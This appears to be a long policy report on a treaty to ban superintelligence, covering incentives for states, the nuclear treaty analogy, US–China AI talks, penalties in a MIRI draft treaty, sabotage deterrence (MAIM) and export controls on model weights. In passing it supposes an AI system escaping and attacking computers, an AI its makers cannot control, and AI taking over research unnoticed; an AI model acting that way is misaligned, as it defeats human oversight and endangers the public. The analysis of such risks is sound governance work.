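Plan A would also give other states a share of the wealth that AI creates. In its scenario, the economy grows so fast that an annual payment to citizens rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If about 340 million Americans received that payment, 1 percent of the total would be $5.4 trillion, or about $680 for everyone on Earth, which would be a lot of money for a poor family.

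It would also be the hardest promise to believe, because the money would arrive years after a country had accepted the restrictions, and only if the forecast of extraordinary growth was right. Rich countries have a poor record on such promises. Most have never met the United Nations' 1970 target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Governments could make the offer more credible by putting shares in AI companies into an international fund when the treaty was signed. A long halt like the one MIRI wants would leave less new income to share.

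Help with monitoring costs is a more modest offer and easier to trust. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects these costs to discourage small countries most, because the costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity of their own. It wants wealthier members to share the expense, and the United States and China to do much of the early work. If monitoring equipment adds 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a data center, equipping a $1 billion site would cost $1 million to $10 million. Donors would have good reason to keep paying, because the monitoring would protect them too.

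A country with a powerful neighbor might care more about security. The United States could promise to defend Japan or South Korea if another party cheated, but it would risk being drawn into a war. Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that such guarantees can work. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

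Weaker promises have failed. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A promise to defend an ally might also be useless against a superintelligence that could defeat the protector. To be useful, the guarantee would have to commit the protector to stopping a superintelligence project before it succeeded, by sanctions or sabotage if necessary.

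Offering other countries a vote would cost no money, but the great powers would have to give up some control. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers," and calls including them a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. Countries that accepted inspections and limits on their own companies might want more of a say than that. The United States and China are unlikely to let others outvote them on how much AI to allow, but they could keep their vetoes over the training thresholds and let all members vote on how to divide computing time and income.

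### What the nuclear treaty offered

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for such a bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they can receive civilian nuclear technology, and the five members with recognized arsenals promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has about 190 members, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team would like at least as many states to join an AI agreement.

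In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found evidence that joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. States with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to join, and Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this, but no statistical correction can remove the problem completely.

It is less clear that civilian technology persuaded states to keep the bargain. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The treaty's five nuclear powers have not disarmed, yet almost all the other members have stayed. Many probably care more about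 keeping their neighbors from getting the bomb than about the benefits they were promised.

The AI chips that run a hospital's model can also help train a forbidden one, whereas most nuclear power plants use uranium that needs much more enrichment before it can go into a bomb. Sharing chips would therefore create at least as much temptation to misuse them as sharing nuclear technology does. AI services could also be worth far more to a country than nuclear power, which provides less than a tenth of the world's electricity, so losing access to them would hurt more.

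The nuclear treaty mainly required countries without nuclear weapons to remain without them. A ban on superintelligence would require the countries closest to building it to stop, which is harder to accept but arguably fairer, because no country would have it. Reserving AGI for allies would bring back the treaty's division between countries that have the technology and countries that don't. After waiting more than 50 years for nuclear disarmament, the excluded countries would probably ask for a date when the restriction would end.

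### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The plan adapts an idea from President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which called for sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use and led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

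Chips suit this kind of bargain because they need replacing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that chips break down with use and become obsolete, so a country that wanted good ones would have to keep following the rules. By contrast, a country given a secret training method could leave the agreement immediately and still use the method.

O'Keefe's plan would regulate advanced AI, but the same offer could support a ban on superintelligence. The plan's main weakness is that it starts with America's allies. If China learned to make equally good chips, it could sell them without any safety conditions, and the coalition could no longer use access to chips as a reward or the loss of access as a threat. The plan would work much better if China joined while it still needed foreign technology.

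### What China would want

An enforced tie may suit China because it is behind. In the worked example, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning joins without being offered any extra benefit. But Chinese leaders would have to believe they were likely to lose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but Beijing may be more optimistic about its own industry.

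Countries with equally capable AI would not necessarily be equally wealthy. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both countries monitor. China would probably want something like that, because matching America in AI would be of little use if it fell far behind in everything else.

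Access to American chips may now be a weak offer. The United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, but Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it builds its own chip industry. Nvidia's interim chief executive said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping such chips to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. The Chinese foreign ministry calls American export controls "economic coercion." Trump wants to sell only older chips and says he would accept selling none, though he admits China would then make its own.

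A wider exchange would be more attractive. The United States could relax its controls for any chip sent to a jointly inspected data center. China would get more computing power, and American inspectors would know where it was. But if the agreement collapsed, China would be a stronger competitor, so the United States would first need confidence in the inspections.

Equal treatment would be a smaller concession. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A would give China equal treatment, but reserving AGI for allies would deny it. On November 16, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups or divide countries by ideology (Jiemian, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026).

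China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These public positions could soften in negotiations, but China is unlikely to help enforce a ban on superintelligence if it would be permanently excluded from AGI. Cheap AI services would not make up for that exclusion. China would probably ask to hold its own AGI-level systems under the same inspections, and agreeing to this would end the restriction of AGI to allies.

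### Middle powers and poor states

Most other countries could not win a race to superintelligence, so they would give up little by joining a ban that protects them. But they would be almost as safe if they stayed out and let others enforce it. An offer to them has to outweigh the advantages of free-riding, which are much smaller than those of winning a race.

A few middle powers are home to chip suppliers the coalition needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the specialized memory that AI chips use. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most leading AI chips. These companies would lose customers under export controls, so their governments could reasonably ask for compensation or guaranteed orders. They could also ask for a real vote, since the controls would not work without their cooperation.

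Taiwan is a special case because China claims it as its own territory and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The United States and TSMC might have to make separate commitments with the same effect. Taiwan would also worry about losing the protection that comes from making chips the world depends on, and it would probably want a stronger security guarantee than anyone has offered.

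Other middle powers have plenty of AI chips but aren't vital to making them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects American and Chinese trade and technology to persuade most of these countries to join. Companies there may lobby against joining, because foreign competitors could ignore the rules and charge less. Local data centers would help win those companies over, especially if foreign customers paid for them.

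Poor states have few chips to inspect, but outsiders could use their territory. A company that wanted to avoid the rules might pay a small country well for a site and a promise not to inspect it closely. Members could also use such a country to hide research they had promised to stop. The coalition would have to outbid the company. It should be able to afford that, and it has reason to, since one forbidden data center abroad could undermine the whole agreement.

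Free monitoring would remove one reason to stay out, but it would not make anyone richer. Many poor countries would get more use from AI services that worked on ordinary phones than from computing time that only a few universities could use. Where electricity is unreliable, power stations might be a better offer than data centers.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. On September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. It would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name is misleading because Trump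 uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

China's statement called it an AI dialogue but was otherwise almost the same, as the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other country. Neither statement mentioned limits on AI training or capabilities.

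On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri went further in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared testing rules would fall well short of a ban, but officials would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous, and any treaty would also require that agreement.

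Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The rule is sensible, but both sides give up little by accepting it, so their agreement is almost no evidence of whether they would accept rules that require them to give up a lot.

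The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super." He gave no details, but the statement was a notable change for a president who had long opposed AI regulation. Bessent said the same day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, the two governments have begun to build trust while continuing to race.

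The next round of the dialogue was set for November 27, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public result from that session is known. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks could let the same officials offer chips or tariff cuts in exchange for inspections. But a trade dispute could then halt the AI talks too, and the current trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027.

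## What can be done to states that refuse or cheat

Some governments will turn down every offer, and some that join may cheat. The MIRI draft proposes penalties for both that escalate from withholding chips to destroying data centers. Scher and colleagues put the threat of force in writing because it has to deter leaders who wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. Most countries would find even the milder penalties hard to bear. The United States and China could bear them more easily, and no higher authority could punish either, so each would rely mainly on its own ability to punish the other.

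### The penalties in the MIRI draft

| Penalty | Trigger | Who decides | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines | A country stays outside the agreement | The treaty's technical body, which must approve each sale | Strong but slow, because the country keeps the chips it has |
| Banning imports of AI services | Companies outside the agreement try to sell AI to members | Each member government | Hurts exporters but does little to stop a military project |
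| Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | A member breaks the rules, or there is credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence | The council can call for sanctions, but members impose them | Expensive for the target, but possibly too late |
| Cyberattacks | Credible evidence that such a project is under way or about to start, usually after milder measures have failed | Any member, with a council review afterwards | A delay of uncertain length |
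| Seizing or destroying hardware | The same as for cyberattacks | Any member, with a council review afterwards | A longer delay, with a risk of war |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests the import ban to protect members' companies from less careful competitors. The draft itself mentions only trade restrictions in general.

A treaty member that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the treaty's executive council could order an inspection, demand closer monitoring or make the accused member give up hardware.

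The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. It could punish a country such as Brazil, but either member could block any ruling against itself. The 15-member council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* could outvote either of them, but it would still have no way to make a superpower obey.

The MIRI draft avoids the veto by letting any member use force without the council's permission. That member would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and could treat an airstrike as an act of war.

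The trigger for force is also too easy to reach, because the draft treats any unauthorized training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A thousand H100s at full speed would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, so a university outside the agreement could exceed it while training a translation model. The draft does require force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in urgent cases members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions or visa bans. But the attacking member would decide whether a case was urgent, and the council would review that decision only afterwards. A safer rule would reserve force for much larger runs, or for governments that refused to stop after a warning.

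### Why chips are the strongest penalty

Refusing to sell chips has two advantages over the other penalties. Nobody has to prove that a country is cheating, and a handful of governments can do it without using force. Nearly all leading AI chips depend on an American designer, usually Nvidia, as well as on TSMC, ASML and one of three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron), so a country can't get around one refusal by paying the others more. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China joined the United States and its close allies.

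*A Tentative Draft* would go well beyond AI chips by also requiring members to get permission before selling outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes many of the chips in cars and home electronics. That would give the coalition power over a country's whole economy, but the penalty would be harder to use because the sellers would lose a large market. Even members would have no automatic right to buy chipmaking machines. Officials would first consider whether the buyer was likely to divert them or leave the treaty.

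Chip denial cannot enforce the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, because reaching that limit takes too few chips. It is more useful against larger runs. At full speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, while 10,000 would need about four months. The coalition would therefore have to limit a hostile country to a few thousand chips. It would also have to stop that country from renting chips elsewhere, which is one reason the draft provides for monitoring how members' data centers are used.

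### How American controls on China have worked

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules repeatedly:

- In January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world. Trump's administration scrapped them in May, two days before companies had to comply.
- In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.
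- In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25 percent. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case the next month.
- By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping such chips to China, and Washington was restricting remote access as well.

Other governments could reasonably conclude that American chip controls are open to negotiation. A treaty would need a firmer rule, such as requiring several members to approve any exception. It should also bar governments from taking a share of the sales, since that would give them a reason to approve more exceptions.

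Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would amount to about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The low and high ends of its range would amount to about 15 and 80 percent.

China's own production of AI chips has grown more slowly than its government would like. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's earlier chips contained parts that an intermediary had ordered from TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines have made it harder for Chinese factories to catch up, but they have also given Beijing a strong reason to pay for a complete domestic industry.

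The controls seem to have reduced the number of chips in China much more than the quality of Chinese AI. China has only about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power but has stayed within months of the United States, perhaps partly because its companies could learn from American models and published research.

China is also an unusually hard target because it has a huge electronics industry and many trading partners. A smaller country would have more trouble getting chips, especially if China helped enforce the controls, but it would not need to smuggle as many. With 6,600 H100s, 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for China, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about six months. Chip denial would delay such a country, but inspectors and spies would still have to watch it.

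### Leaving the agreement or helping from abroad

Under the MIRI draft, a member could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests," a phrase common in arms treaties. It would need to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would hand over its chip clusters and chipmaking machines or let inspectors disable them permanently. Since any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s counts as a cluster, the country would lose nearly all of its AI industry. Other members could still attack it after it withdrew if it began to build superintelligence.

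A year's notice would give inspectors time to work, but a government that expelled them could use that year to train an AI. One million H100-equivalents running at full speed for 12 months could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, three times the rough estimate given earlier for training an AI that could automate AI research. The treaty should therefore require a departing country to switch off its clusters on the day it gives notice.

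Scher and colleagues mention three stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. Or members could put important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate them. All three would work without the cooperation of a government that had already decided to race. The first two would need excellent security, because a hacker who gained control of either one could shut down every hospital and business that relied on those chips.

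People could also take forbidden knowledge out of the coalition. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, cited by Scher and colleagues, guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model. A country that hired even a few of them could gain a great deal.

Members would forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere in the world. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop the work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants people who break these rules to risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. The team also wants to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to rogue states.

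Prosecution can come too late to stop weapons technology from spreading. Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and used them to build Pakistan's nuclear program. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. Offering researchers other work might prevent similar cases. In 1994, the United States, Russia and other governments set up a center that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. The MIRI team proposes a similar program for AI developers whose work the treaty would end.

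### Deterrence by sabotage

If China cheated, the United States could not rely on a council in which China had a veto. It would have to threaten China's AI projects itself, and China would have to do the same in return. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments will do this even without a treaty. Their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, works as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies watch rival AI projects.
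2. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, a rival interferes in secret. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
3. If that fails, the rival attacks openly, for example by disabling a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. As a further step, it could bomb the data center or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
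5. Because each government expects this response, none of them makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that MAIM could therefore work even if the victim never learned who had sabotaged its project. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could agree on something more stable.

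To reduce the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They also suggest building data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. With those additions, MAIM begins to resemble the last two penalties in the MIRI draft. The main difference is that MIRI would attach the penalties to a ban with definite limits, while under MAIM each government would judge when its rival had gone too far.

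### Whether a rival would see the danger in time

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at what they call an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They think a large fleet of such systems designing the next generation would clearly justify sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* replies that the red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. From outside, a data center full of AI programs doing research might look much like one full of customer-service programs.

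The chance of catching a secret recursion depends heavily on how long this final stage lasts. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, warns that it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months or years. If a spy agency had a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret recursion, it would have a 72 percent chance of discovering one that lasted a year, but only about a 5 percent chance if it lasted two weeks. If recursion might be that fast, governments need an earlier red line, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support such a line.

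They also deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have hinted that a cyberattack could draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but AI could take over research gradually inside a private company, and even its managers might disagree about when people had stopped being in charge.

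### Whether sabotage would stop a project or start a war

An attack might only delay a determined government. *Refining MAIM* doubts that sabotage could stop such a government from making progress, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe a similar objection from researchers at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. A government loses much the same thing, its program, whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

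Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The racing government would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research. It might also choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Both effects are plausible, but they would only slow a race, and a ban on superintelligence needs a threat strong enough to end one.

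In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he made earlier with two RAND colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think stopping an AI project would be easier than that, because leading projects depend on a few enormous data centers that give off too much heat to hide underground, companies' computer security is poor, and an attacker could block the supply of new chips for months or years. They are probably right about a project that needs all its chips in one place, but Mazarr's count of targets is more realistic if a government has already spread its chips among many sites.

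He also worries that both sides would watch each other with growing suspicion, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Even a low error rate could be dangerous. If there were a 2 percent chance each month that one side would wrongly believe the other was about to succeed, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years would be 70 percent. Agencies could wait for stronger evidence, but they would then be more likely to miss a real project.

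Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that rules about escalation would reduce them. Governments would probably spy on and sabotage each other even without a theory to guide them, but an official policy could persuade leaders that they were expected to attack, or make them fear looking weak if they held back. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford finds it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction of what states will do or advice about what they should do. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that states will attempt sabotage than as an argument that the result will be stable.

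Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country total control. Each side could then protect itself by keeping up with the other and making its own society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience and does not try to slow progress toward advanced AI.

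Resilience is sensible protection against terrorists and ordinary cyberattacks. But Mazarr would also hide, disperse and harden American AI facilities, which would make a ban much harder to inspect and enforce. His plan depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. If progress were sudden, rivals would have given up their best chance to stop a superintelligence project, and a promise not to attack would not protect against an AI that its makers could not control.

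### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A proposes that the United States and China put their AI data centers where the other could destroy them, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction." If China threw out the inspectors and began to race, the United States could destroy China's data centers, and China could respond the same way if the United States did this, so neither government would gain a lasting lead by breaking the agreement openly.

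Critics object that this rewards whoever strikes first. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of computing power, and an attack would destroy 95 of the target's. A surprise attack would leave the attacker with 100 units and the victim with five. But an attack on data centers would not destroy the victim's missiles, so the victim could retaliate and leave the attacker with five units as well. A first strike makes sense only if the attacker can prevent retaliation or believes that the victim's leaders would be too frightened to order it.

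Hidden chips create a more serious problem. If the attacker had another 1.5 units at secret sites, it would end the exchange with 6.5 units against the victim's five. If it had hidden 15, it would have four times the victim's computing power. Destroying the declared data centers makes every hidden chip more valuable, so the threat's effectiveness is limited by how well inspectors can find hidden chips beforehand.

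AI could also upset the balance if it improved a country's missile defenses so much that the country expected to survive retaliation, which is one reason to limit AI abilities before relying on this threat. Kill switches would achieve much the same result without explosions or deaths, but a nervous leader might press a button more readily than order an airstrike.

### North Korea and Iran

Sanctions can fail to stop a weapons program, as they did in North Korea. The country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test and tightened them several times over the next 11 years. North Korea became poorer but kept building weapons. In 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 nuclear warheads.

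Enforcement has also weakened as relations among the great powers have worsened. In 2022, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in 2024 Russia ended the mandate of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. North Korea has also found other ways to raise money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

An AI agreement that included China would have leverage over North Korea, because most of North Korea's trade is with China. But sanctions would be useless once a government had built superintelligence, and a leader who believed the technology would secure his rule might accept years of poverty to get it. The coalition would have to impose its harshest sanctions while a project was still small, based on evidence that many governments might find unconvincing.

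Iran's enemies have tried sabotage and force as well as sanctions. Around 2010, a computer virus called Stuxnet, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, then began to exceed them after Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. In April 2021, two days after an explosion damaged its main enrichment plant, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to the level needed for a bomb.

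Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The attacks destroyed a great deal of equipment. An early American military assessment estimated that they had set the nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which left outsiders knowing less about the program than before. Inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium were. UN sanctions returned that September.

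Data centers would be easier to hit than the enrichment plant Iran had built inside a mountain, and advanced chips would be harder to replace than centrifuges. But model weights would be easier to move than uranium, which Iran had to transport in heavy containers. An AI project could copy its weights to another country before it was bombed, so an attack would be most useful before training was finished.

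Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike China and the United States. Its experience suggests that force can delay a weaker country's project by months or years, but gives little reason to think that either superpower could safely do the same to the other.

### Middle powers against the superpowers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, proposes using these measures against the United States and China. Countries with no realistic chance of winning the race to superintelligence would form a coalition without waiting for the two superpowers to trust each other. The coalition would pressure anyone trying to build superintelligence and invite the superpowers to join.

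Their strongest leverage would be the chip supply. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands stopped exporting advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines, neither superpower could expand its data centers for long. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that even allies of a country attempting an intelligence recursion would be gravely concerned, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them too.

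However, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defense, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Washington could threaten to withdraw its protection or cut off the supply of American parts for ASML's machines. A boycott would also leave the superpowers with the millions of chips they already own, so it would have to begin well before either was close to superintelligence. Sabotage would be even riskier for countries that could not defend themselves against retaliation.

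The coalition would be more credible if it began with a smaller demand. Chip-producing countries could, for example, refuse to sell chips to any new data center that did not admit international inspectors. Both superpowers could accept that condition without giving up their AI industries, and the suppliers would need to stay united only long enough to make refusing worse than agreeing.

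## Using export law to limit AGI to allies

Even if penalties kept every country from building superintelligence, governments would still have to decide who could have AGI. Export law is the obvious tool, because governments already use it to control which foreigners receive sensitive technology. The United States has tried twice to apply it to AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 favored 18 allies, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect at once, but it shut out allies along with everyone else. The United States has therefore not tested a rule that limits the most capable models to allies.

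### Weights, queries and employees

American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. The government's power differs depending on whether a company sends a model's weights abroad, lets foreigners query the model over the internet, or lets foreign employees work on it in the United States.

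*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. However, the regulations generally exclude software that is already public, so export law might not stop a company from posting an AGI's weights publicly online. Congress would probably have to forbid that separately.

Queries are much harder to control, because the user receives only an answer and the weights stay in the data center. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was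 still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the government would have a weak argument that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. The argument is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States also excludes compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

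Alternatively, officials could treat particular answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the legal definition arguably covers them. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if the company's filters did not work.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, including an employee, counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. American permanent residents are exempt. A foreign engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology, while one who only types questions into the finished model is much like a customer. Rozenshtein warns that a strict rule could lock out researchers needed to fix a dangerous fault and would make it hard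 for American companies to recruit abroad.

Export law is therefore strongest over transfers of model weights, which an allied AGI project would most need to control because nobody can take back copied weights. But a customer without the weights could still use an AGI to design a weapon or do AI research, so governments would also need clear authority over access.

Export law would do little to enforce the ban on superintelligence. It governs what leaves a country or reaches foreigners, so an American company could train a forbidden system at home with American staff without breaking any export rules. American controls also would not cover an AGI that a Chinese company had built independently.

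### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Earlier controls had kept chips from particular countries and buyers. The new rule applied worldwide and covered AI model weights for the first time, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025).

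The controls on weights applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe how the rule divided the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies had preferential access.
- Most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get almost nothing.

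This fixed threshold would have weakened over time, as MIRI's would. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, by December 2026 a company could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from January 2025 with about an eighth of the computation, and then send the weights anywhere without a license.

Some of the strongest objections came from friendly countries in the middle tier. The 18 favored allies included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not Poland, Israel or Switzerland. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18, although goods move freely among all 27. Many American technology companies also warned that the rule would harm their business, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

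In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Trump administration did not replace the rule with another general system. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the rule rescinded, but Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 that the administration had adopted a policy of not enforcing it. If Mayer Brown is right, a later president might be able to revive the controls on weights without writing a new rule.

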